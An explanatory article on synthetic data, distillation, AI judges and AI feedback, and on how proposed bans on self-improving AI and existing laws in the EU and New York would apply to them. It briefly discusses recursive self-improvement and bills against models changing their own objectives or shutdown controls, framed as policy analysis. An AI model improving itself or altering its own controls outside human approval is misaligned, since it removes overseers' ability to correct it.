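# When AI models train other AI models: synthetic data, distillation and AI feedback under proposed bans on self-improving AI

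## What happens when one AI model trains another?

AI developers routinely use one AI model to train another. The existing model may write examples for the new model to learn from, or solve problems and have the new model imitate its solutions. It may also grade the new model's work or pick the better of two replies. In each case, the existing model is called the teacher and the new one the student. Anyone who proposes to ban AI from improving AI must say whether the ban covers this practice.

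### Weights and training

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, numbers that set how strongly the units of its network act on one another. The largest models have a trillion or more weights, and nobody sets them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes training as the repeated adjustment of these weights in response to examples. A teacher model therefore only needs to supply material, which a training program uses to make small changes to the student model's weights.

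Developers first pre-train the model by feeding it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At each position in a text, the training program calculates a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the penalty.

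The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B, asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, gave the right name but then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

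Fine-tuning, one part of that further training, applies the same arithmetic as pre-training to a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, such as questions paired with good answers. The model learns to imitate the answers token by token.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of copying a given answer. Each attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from people's preferences or from a verifier, a check that does not rest on a model's opinion, such as a unit test for code or a known solution to a problem. This stage used to take a small share of chip time. By Lambert's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of chip time on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million on pre-training the underlying model, and the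 share has grown since.

### Four practices in one example

Suppose a company wants a small model to tutor school pupils in maths. Each step below is common practice.

The developer first has last year's model write problems for the tutor to learn from, perhaps a hundred thousand of them. These problems are synthetic data, which means training examples that a model, rather than a person, writes, rewrites or labels. The older model passes only text to the tutor. People still write the instructions for generating that text, and *Ask to Distill* (2026) includes a real example. The instruction is to write a new problem from any field of mathematics, hard enough that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve it and unlike any famous contest problem, and to output only the problem, without a solution. A person set the subject, difficulty and format once, and the model then made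 up every problem.

It is hard to judge the quality of such problems without using more models. *CHIMERA* (2026) compared model-written problems in maths and physics with problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that human experts compiled. Two AI models ranked the problems blind, and both gave the model-written ones higher scores on average. The researchers used different models for writing and ranking so that no model would favour its own work, but the separation was incomplete because OpenAI and Google had each made one of the writing models and one of the ranking models.

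In 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team did something close to the invented company's first step. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) says the team used its earlier maths model to write additional pre-training text for the next one, and it calls the team's methods "self-improvement techniques". The new base model scored 66.8 on MATH, a standard test of competition problems, 5.3 points above its predecessor. The gain cannot all be attributed to the model-written text, because the two models also differed in other ways.

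Our company now has problems without solutions, so it has a much larger model solve them and trains the tutor to reproduce the results. This is distillation, which means training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs, or the teacher's probabilities over possible outputs. It is called compression distillation when the student is smaller and cheaper than the teacher and is meant to keep as much of the teacher's ability as possible.

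Distillation can train a student model on a teacher model's text or on its probabilities for each possible next token. Suppose the teacher is solving x² = 16 and has written "so x =". It gives a probability of 0.8 to "±", 0.15 to "4" and 0.05 to everything else. A student trained on text alone learns only that "±" came next. If it trains on probabilities, the penalty becomes −Σ q log p, where q is the teacher's probability for each possible token, p is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The student then also learns that "4" was a plausible alternative and that almost every other token was very unlikely. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) notes that most recent distillation of language models nonetheless uses text. One reason is that a developer who queries another company's model usually gets only the text back.

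In a third version, on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution and the teacher scores it token by token. In a common form, the score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher gives a token 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the score is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student 0.5, the score is −2.3 and the token becomes less likely. The student gets corrections at the points where it goes wrong, which it would never reach by copying the teacher's clean solutions. In all three versions, people choose the teacher, the size of the student and which solutions to throw away.

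Next the tutor practises on new problems, which also came without solutions. A verifier would have no answer key to use, so the company asks a third model, called a judge, to mark the work. *Semantic Voting* (2025) describes judges as giving numerical scores or yes-or-no decisions, which developers use either to filter training data or as the reward in reinforcement learning. If the tutor writes eight solutions to a problem and the judge passes three, the company can fine-tune the tutor on those three, or use reinforcement learning to make them more likely and the other five less likely. Either way, the tutor learns from its own writing, and the judge contributes only the verdicts. People chose to use a judge instead of keeping to problems with known answers, and they decided what it should look for and whether sound working can make up for a wrong answer.

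The tutor's tone has no right answer to check, so the company collects pairs of replies to the same pupil, one brisk and one patient, and asks a fourth model which is better. It uses many thousands of these comparisons, called preference labels, to train a reward model, which can then give any reply a numerical score. Reinforcement learning uses those scores to train the tutor. Labels or grades are called AI feedback when they come from a model instead of the human raters developers would otherwise have used. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which the company Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles, and a model picks the reply that fits them better. One principle for the tutor might be to let pupils try the next step before showing it to them. Much of the appeal of AI feedback is its low cost. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar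 or more, and that of an AI label at under a cent.

### Self-improvement or ordinary tools?

In each of the four jobs, people made a few general decisions, and a model then made a very large number of specific ones that perhaps nobody ever read. Whether the tutor seems like a product of human engineering or of AI improving AI depends largely on which set of decisions one looks at.

Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's research laboratory, classify these practices as self-improvement in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They distinguish types of self-improvement by what a system can change about itself. When models create synthetic data, the weights and the training data can change. When models supply AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI, the objective can change too. The most extensive type is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems,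 which then do the same. There the architecture and all of the code can also change. Weston and Foerster call this vision "currently theoretical". *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, also counts model-written training data as a method of self-improvement.

However, the classification is a weak basis for a ban. Its first category is ordinary training on given data with a fixed objective, including pre-training, so it counts every language model as a case of self-improvement. It also has no category for distillation from a different model. Each technical entry describes a system that changes itself, but the invented tutor learned from four other models.

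Engineers tend to treat the same methods as tools. Lambert's textbook states that the leading models need synthetic data to reach their best performance. His post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process, followed by a great deal of filtering and reinforcement learning. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, the legal scholar Sokhansanj (2026) calls distillation common practice and cites Elon Musk's courtroom testimony that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

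The two camps overlap more than this suggests. Weston and Foerster call synthetic data and model judges "standard building blocks". In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay for the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert grants that today's models "are performing self-improvement" and denies only that the process is fully recursive. He argues that full recursion would require a closed loop, larger gains with each round, and no friction. All three describe the same pipelines but leave open which features should matter to a rule. Four answers seem worth testing.

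One view is that all of it counts as self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or of its own outputs. If last year's model and the tutor are versions of one system, the problem-writing fits this definition. But so would asking last year's model to remove poor examples from a dataset, and a rule that broad would cover a great deal of routine work.

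The opposite answer is that none of it counts, because people design the pipeline and models only run it. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*. They trained two open models on text the models had written themselves, with almost no human design in between. After three rounds without any prompting text, the smaller model's average score on a set of standard tests fell from 59.9 to 58.6, and the larger one's from 65.3 to 63.6. They conclude that the gains others report probably come from human-designed pipelines that "inject external intelligence". The experiment shows that the models' bare output was not enough to raise their scores, but it did not include any of the well-designed pipelines, so the conclusion about where their gains come from is an inference.

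Whether training by a model counts as AI improving AI may depend on the result. Under the surpassing test, it counts only if the student ends up better than the teacher. The tutor shows one difficulty with this test, since it might well beat last year's model at school maths and still fall far short of the large model whose solutions it copied. Another difficulty is deciding what the student should be better at. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a more capable system is not necessarily more capable of producing further improvements. An excellent maths tutor, for example, may be no use for building models. Researchers seldom properly measure gains in the ability to produce improvements. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, but only 4 of them had compared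 the earlier and later procedures from the same starting point on the same budget.

The answer may instead depend on where the training signal comes from. Chen, Wang and Qu rank signals by strength, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement follows that ranking. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a corrective signal matters because it adds a criterion missing from a model's imitation of itself, which gives a reason to expect this pattern. On this view, the answer would differ for different parts of the tutor's training. The marks the company used were a model's opinion, whereas checking final answers against known solutions would have provided correction from outside any model. The tone labels are harder to place, because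 people wrote the principles but the fourth model decided what they meant for each reply.

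## What do proposed bans and existing laws say about models that train models?

As of early December 2026, none of the bans on self-improving AI proposed by politicians and campaigners had become law. Few of the proposals mention synthetic data, distillation, judges or AI feedback, so the only way to tell whether they cover these practices is to apply their wording to a case such as the maths tutor. Laws in the European Union and New York name some of the practices, but only to help decide which models to regulate.

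### Bans on AI improving AI

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at all cognitive tasks), published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The plan's first phase consists of laws and institutions meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. One condition of this phase is "No AIs improving other AIs".

Taken literally, the condition could cover a lot of ordinary software, because people have called hand-written programs AI for decades. The plan therefore limits the policy that would enforce it to "found systems", which developers find through mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand.

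A language model is a found system because an optimisation procedure sets its weights. The training program that runs the procedure is ordinary code, so training a model does not in itself involve one AI improving another. A unit test or a proof checker written by a programmer is also ordinary code. Under this definition, a found system improves the tutor if the company uses a judge model to mark the tutor's answers, but not if it compares them with an answer key. The models that write problems and supply preference labels are also found systems.

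Distillation is harder to classify because the plan's condition depends on the word "improving". A small model trained to copy a large model's solutions usually improves but remains worse than the large model. In everyday English, the large model has improved the small one. On that reading, the ban covers compression distillation, even though this kind of training doesn't make the world's most capable model any more capable.

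When the authors presented the plan online, one reader doubted that the condition belonged in it, thinking it would address few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. One author replied that the definition of found systems had made the policy much less burdensome, because it now applied to "a very small subset of all AI activities". The reader then asked whether the definition still covered nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, since they all run on weights found by optimisation. If so, the reader wrote, the policy was "still fairly onerous".

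The objection seems right for the four practices. The definition exempts most of the world's software, but it classifies programs by how they were produced, and all current language models were produced in the same way. In each of the four practices, both the teacher and the student are found systems, so the definition exempts none of them.

A March 2024 statement relies on human approval instead. A group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on several red lines at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. One is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The statement says this includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

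The addition matters for distillation because it counts a new model that is about as able as the system that made it. Otherwise, a developer could argue that the tutor is a different model from its teachers, so nothing has improved itself. A very good distilled student might qualify, though a much weaker one would not. In either case, the company that built the tutor would not cross this red line, because its staff chose every teacher and started every step.

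How much the red line protects depends on what counts as approval. If people only have to approve a pipeline once, the red line permits all four practices at any scale. If they must approve each example or label, it forbids nearly all of them, since the point of using a model is to avoid that work.

A commenter in another online discussion raised the same difficulty about a similar red line. The commenter noted that AI companies already use AI to write code and supply feedback, and that even distillation could count as self-improvement. A ban on only fully autonomous self-improvement would not cover these practices, but a company could comply with it by having a person rubber-stamp the AI's decisions, which might hardly slow the company down. The commenter suggested instead limiting how well AI agents may perform on long real-world tasks, such as running a small business. Under such a rule,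 developers could use any of the four practices until a student model reached the limit.

### Limits on computing power

Other proposals limit how much computing a model may use. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on training and a second cap on how fast a system may compute when it runs.

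A draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence could cause human extinction, proposes a much stricter limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

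A limit of this kind applies to a model whether people or another model wrote its training data. But a teacher model also uses computing power to write that data, and if this counts towards the student's total, the total can be much larger.

Two rules of thumb show how large. Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token of training text, and having a finished model write text takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion weights writes 2 trillion tokens, and a developer trains a student with 8 billion weights on all of them:

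- The teacher's writing takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.
- The student's training takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The teacher's writing took about 17 times as much computing as the student's training. If only the training counts, the draft treaty would allow the project with approval and monitoring. If the writing counts too, the total is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the treaty would prohibit the project.

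Scher and colleagues express their limits in "total training FLOP", which leaves unclear whether the teacher's computation counts. Their inspection plan suggests that it might not. Inspectors would first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. A teacher that writes training data is an existing model being run, and from the chips alone it would look much like one that answers customers' questions. The treaty would permit a great deal of such use because it aims to preserve access to current AI applications.

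Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers takes so little computing that thresholds hardly affect it. If the tutor has 3 billion weights and trains on 100,000 worked solutions of 1,000 tokens each, the fine-tuning takes about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than a five-thousandth of the lower threshold, although the tutor's pre-training would add far more to its total.

The draft treaty's second restriction, on research that contributes to frontier AI, could matter more for models that train models. It is included because better algorithms are expected to keep making models more capable even if training runs stay small. Inspectors would check that runs in the monitored range use only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist. Distillation and synthetic data are old enough to be on such a list. If they were, developers could keep using them in their current form, but research into better ways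 for models to teach other models could be illegal.

The EU counts the compute a teacher model uses to generate synthetic data toward the training compute of the model trained on it. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Recital 111, part of the explanatory text that precedes the act's articles, that total includes compute used for methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 follow the recital and include the compute used to generate synthetic data. They also treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

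The 8-billion-weight student's own training falls just short of 10^23 FLOP, but adding the compute its teacher used to write the training text brings the total well above that mark, though still far below 10^25. The solutions used in distillation are also text that a model wrote for training, so they should count too. The recital does not mention judges or preference labels, but its general wording seems to fit them as well, because developers use both to make a model more capable before release.

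The recital also does not mention the computing used to train the teacher, which can be the largest amount of all. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a model roughly the size of the teacher in the example. If that figure counted toward the student's total, the student would be above the systemic-risk threshold from the start. So would almost any small model that learned from a large one, including the maths tutor, though one could argue that the figure should count because the teacher's ability came from that training.

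A developer who buys text from another company's model knows how many tokens it bought but often doesn't know how many weights the model has, so it can only guess how much compute was used to generate the text.

None of this makes it illegal in the EU to use one model to train another. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have extra duties, such as testing the model, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents. The act includes synthetic data among the inputs that contribute to a model's capabilities, but does not address whether using it amounts to AI improving AI.

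### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature dealt more directly with small models distilled from large ones. The RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025, requires the developers of the largest models to write safety plans and report incidents. That version defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The definition also included any model made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, if the new model's computing cost more than $5 million.

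Without the clause, a developer could have trained one enormous model, distilled most of its ability into a smaller one, and released only the smaller one, which would have fallen below the threshold. The legislature was concerned with dangerous abilities passing from one model to another, and the clause applied whether or not the student model became better than its teacher.

The act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Supervised learning means training on examples that come with the desired answer. Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions and training on its probabilities both clearly qualify. Synthetic data might also qualify if a larger model wrote it, although maths problems without solutions would be very unlikely to give a student capabilities similar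 to its teacher's.

The definition may not cover on-policy distillation, which resembles reinforcement learning more than training on given answers. Reinforcement learning with a judge's grades or a reward model's scores seems to fall outside the definition. If the company instead fine-tunes the tutor on solutions that a larger judge has approved, the technique is supervised, and one could argue that it uses the judge's output.

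The definition also leaves out students that are as large as their teachers or larger. The distillation clause would therefore have covered a company compressing a big model into a small one, but not a company using last year's model to write training data for a bigger successor, which is much closer to what people fear from self-improving AI. The successor might well have exceeded the main threshold anyway through its own training.

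The clause appears to have been dropped. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it close to SB 53, California's AI transparency law. SB 53 defines a frontier model by compute alone, with a threshold of 10^26 operations that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It has no separate category for distilled models. Under such a definition, a developer has to count only the operations used to train the student model, not those used to train its teacher.

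### The bills of 2026

In September 2026, US congressman Ro Khanna announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act and gave CNBC a summary. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, described the bill from CNBC's report without having seen the text. The bill would ban models that "recursively self-improve" and models that change their core objectives or their containment or shutdown controls "on their own". The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

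The summary describes the banned models by what they do to themselves, and last year's model does nothing to itself by writing problems for the tutor. A model that trains repeatedly on its own best answers fits the description more closely, but people usually start each round and choose how to select the answers. The words about core objectives are relevant to AI feedback because preference labels shape what a model aims for. In ordinary use, however, the developer decides to change the student's behaviour and the teacher supplies labels for that purpose, so no model has changed its objectives on its own.

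Another part of Khanna's plan, the new agency, might affect the four practices more. It would license both training and deployment, focusing on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It could therefore set conditions on how these companies use teacher models, however courts interpreted "recursively self-improve".

That phrase, or a shorter version of it, also appears in descriptions of a bill by California state senator Jerry McNerney. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that lawmakers wanted a "temporary moratorium on self-improving artificial intelligence". Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) said McNerney's bill would pause development of "recursive self-improvement technology".

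Under Weston and Foerster's definitions, a moratorium on self-improving AI would stop much of the industry's routine work, while a pause on only recursive self-improvement, which they consider still theoretical, might at first stop nothing. A ban's scope will therefore depend far more on the definition in its final text than on its title.

Of the proposed bills, California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act comes closest to naming the four practices. State senator Josh Becker introduced it with state attorney general Rob Bonta on 7 December 2026. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the largest AI companies "would have to wait before using new models internally to train others". The bill would also cap the share of their computing power that goes to recursive self-improvement. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review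 both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, but did not name them.

The waiting period would apply to all four practices if "train" has its broad meaning, because a judge's grades and a labeller's preferences train the student just as worked solutions do. Whether a lab had to wait would depend on the teacher's age. If one of the five labs were building the tutor, it could keep using last year's model to write problems but could not yet use a large model it finished last week to supply solutions. The student's quality would not matter, so the lab would have to wait even to distill the new model into a much weaker one. The word "internally" may leave a gap, since a lab could perhaps use a new model that a competitor had already released.

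The cap would require someone to decide how much of a lab's computing counts as recursive self-improvement, which Focal News explains as AI systems that "build more capable successors". Suppose a lab uses 10% of its computing to have an existing model write training data, 5% to have models grade a new model's answers, and 40% for the training that uses those data and grades. Recursive self-improvement takes up 15% of the lab's computing if only the writing and grading count, and 55% if the training counts too. A 20% cap would allow the lab to continue under the first count but force it to change most of its work under the second.

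A day after the bill's introduction, the same outlet gave a different account, in which the two limits are not automatic. Under that version, the Office of Emergency Services could restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, or delay the internal deployment of new frontier models, if it found that AI was advancing at a pace that threatened security or developers' control of their systems. A delay would keep a new model from doing any job inside the company, including all four kinds of teaching. A restriction on automated research might cover less, because a company could argue that producing a hundred thousand maths problems is routine production and not research.

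In both accounts, developers would have to publish monthly reports on their use of computing power. In the first, the reports would separate safety work from capabilities work, and independent evaluators would verify them. Training by AI feedback would be hard to classify as either, because the same round of preference labels can make a model both more harmless and more useful.

KQED's *California Lawmakers Look to Pace AI Development Amid Concerns Over ‘Explosive Growth’* reported that Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, had both expressed support for new measures, though not necessarily for the proposed California bills, which had only just begun moving through the legislature.

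Rep. George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act with the Republican Pat Harrigan. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by his office, the bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to track how AI systems "autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models". It would not restrict the practice. Whitesides said he was concerned about what happens when people "let machines train machines".

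The bill would allow federal evaluators to ask developers for figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of "work completed without human review". Those estimates could vary widely with the unit of work. Models did almost all of the work without review if each of the tutor's problems, solutions, grades and labels counts as a piece of work, but almost none if the unit is the decision to run a pipeline. Two companies with identical methods could therefore report very different figures, which may be why the bill also lets evaluators ask how developers made their estimates.

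Some bills target superintelligence itself. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would ban it permanently and create a federal department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). ControlAI has drafted a similar bill for the United Kingdom with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, and expects supportive lawmakers to introduce it. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, a short public summary, the bill would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI and "monitor and restrict the precursors" to it. The summary does not define "precursors", but they are likely to include systems that improve other systems, since ControlAI made "No AIs improving other AIs" a condition of its 2024 plan. If the bill defined such systems as broadly as the plan did, it could restrict all four practices long before anyone came close to superintelligence.

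The table shows how each text applies to the four practices. "Yes" means the wording covers a practice, even if the only consequence is that the compute it uses counts towards a threshold. Entries for the 2026 bills are based on public summaries and news reports.

| Text and status | Synthetic data | Distillation | Grades from a judge | AI preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* (campaign plan, 2024) | Yes, if the student improves | Yes, if "improving" means better than before | Yes, if the student improves | Yes, if the student improves |
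| IDAIS-Beijing red line (scientists' statement, 2024) | No, if people approve and assist | No, if people approve and assist | No, if people approve and assist | No, if people approve and assist |
| *Keep the Future Human* (proposal, 2025) | Only through the compute cap | Only through the compute cap | Only through the compute cap | Only through the compute cap |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (proposal, 2025) | Unclear whether the teacher's compute counts | Unclear whether the teacher's compute counts | Unclear | Unclear |
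| EU AI Act (in force) | Yes, counts towards compute | Yes for text the teacher writes | Probably, under the general wording | Probably, under the general wording |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 (clause apparently dropped since) | Only from a larger teacher to a smaller, similarly able student | Yes, above $5 million; on-policy distillation doubtful | Not in reinforcement learning; otherwise unclear | Probably not |
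| Human Control Over AI Act (planned US bill) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not, if people direct the training |
| McNerney's pause bill (introduced in California) | Depends on the definition of self-improvement | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (introduced in California) | Yes, if the teacher is new; cap unclear | Yes, if the teacher is new; cap unclear | Probably, if the teacher is new; cap unclear | Probably, if the teacher is new; cap unclear |
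| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (introduced in US Congress) | No ban; may appear in estimates | No ban; may appear in estimates | No ban; may appear in estimates | No ban; may appear in estimates |
| ControlAI's UK bill (draft) | Depends on the meaning of "precursors" | Depends on the meaning of "precursors" | Depends on the meaning of "precursors" | Depends on the meaning of "precursors" |

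## Is anything gained when a large model is distilled into a smaller one?

Whether compression distillation gains anything depends on what the student is compared with. The student is smaller than its teacher and usually less capable, so distillation of this kind looks less like AI improving AI than the other practices do. But the student can also be far better than it would have been without a teacher.

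### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). Developers could improve almost any system by training many networks and averaging their predictions, but running all of those networks for every user took too much computation. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that one small network could learn to imitate such a group, and the three Google researchers made the method more general.

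They started from the observation that a network's probabilities for wrong answers contain information. A network that recognises a photo of a BMW might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but it will still be many times higher than the probability for "carrot".

To produce probabilities, a network first gives each possible answer a raw score. It then converts the scores with this formula:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

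Here z_i is the score for answer i, q_i is its probability, and the sum runs over all possible answers. T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order, so the small differences between wrong answers have more effect on the student.

Suppose a teacher model with a three-word vocabulary is completing the sentence "A shape with four equal sides is a". The student model is early in training and rates "square" and "banana" as about equally likely.

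| Word | Teacher's score | Teacher's probability, T = 1 | Teacher's probability, T = 2 | Student's score | Student's probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rhombus | 6 | 0.879 | 0.705 | 2 | 0.576 |
| square | 4 | 0.119 | 0.259 | 0 | 0.212 |
| banana | 0 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.212 |

The training program calculates the penalty −Σ q log p, using the teacher's probabilities (q) and the student's (p) at the same temperature. The three words contribute 0.389, 0.403 and 0.054, for a total of 0.846. Even a perfect copy of the teacher would get a penalty of 0.714, because the teacher spreads its probability across the three words, so only the remaining 0.132 comes from differences between the student's probabilities and the teacher's.

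To reduce the penalty, the program moves each of the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. It raises the probability of "rhombus", raises that of "square" a little and lowers that of "banana" a lot. Ordinary fine-tuning on the word "rhombus" would have lowered "square" and "banana" by the same amount, since the student gave them equal probabilities and neither is the word in the example. With the teacher's probabilities, the student learns from a single sentence that "square" nearly fits.

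When the right answer is known, Hinton and colleagues recommend combining this penalty with the ordinary one:

L = a × T² × (−Σ q log p) + (1 − a) × (−log p_correct)

The weight a sets the balance between the two parts, and p_correct is the student's probability for the right answer at temperature 1. The factor T² compensates for the smaller adjustments that the first part produces at higher temperatures. In the example, p_correct is 0.787, so the ordinary penalty is 0.240. If a is 0.9, the total is 0.9 × 4 × 0.846 + 0.1 × 0.240, or about 3.07. The researchers usually got the best results with a much lower weight on the ordinary penalty. A language model's training program repeats this calculation for every token in the text, over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

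Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network with 146 errors had none of the usual protections against memorising its training images.

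A second test gives stronger evidence. The researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after they corrected its overall bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits, such as a 2 that slightly resembled a 3.

### Learning from the teacher's text

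When a developer has only the teacher's text, each completed sentence gives the student just one word. But if the teacher in the example completed the sentence a thousand times, it would write "rhombus" about 879 times, "square" about 119 times and "banana" about twice. With enough text, the student can learn roughly the same probabilities.

Text can also include the teacher's working, which may be thousands of tokens long and shows the student how to reach an answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a student can learn this way. Their teacher, DeepSeek's R1 model, had become good at reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning with automatic checks on its answers. It has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. The researchers used R1 to generate 800,000 training samples, then fine-tuned six smaller open models from Alibaba's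 Qwen and Meta's Llama families on those samples. The students received no reinforcement learning.

The researchers also trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps on maths, code and science problems. The table shows the percentage of problems that this model, the teacher and four of the students solved on a single attempt. AIME is a difficult American maths contest, MATH-500 contains mostly easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

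| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

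The 32-billion-weight model scored 25.6 points higher on AIME after learning from a teacher model than after practising on its own. The distilled version reached 91% of R1's score with about a twentieth of the weights. No student scored higher than the teacher on any of these tests.

However, the two Qwen models did not have equal resources, because the distilled one also benefited from the large amount of compute used to train R1. The experiment therefore shows that distillation can produce a good small model with little additional compute once a good large one exists. Longer or better reinforcement learning might also have narrowed the gap.

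Learning to reason by practice alone seems especially hard for small models. In early experiments, Guo and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion weights and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. A later attempt with a 7-billion-weight model specialised in maths reached 22.3%. That is far below the 55.5% scored by the distilled student of the same size, though the two started from different models.

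### When a teacher stops helping

The teacher's advantage over ordinary training data can also disappear. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on up to 939,000 instructions paired with good responses. The teacher was a Llama model with 70 billion weights, first fine-tuned on the same examples. The students had 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and learned from the teacher's probabilities, both on the responses in the dataset and on text the students wrote themselves.

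Distillation helped when examples were scarce. With 10,000 examples, the 8-billion-weight student averaged 44.7 on five tests after distillation, compared with 42.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. With 80,000, ordinary fine-tuning was slightly ahead, by 48.7 to 48.2. With all 939,000, the two methods were practically equal at about 51.5. In a check with Qwen models on the full dataset, distillation scored 2 points lower, mostly because of one test.

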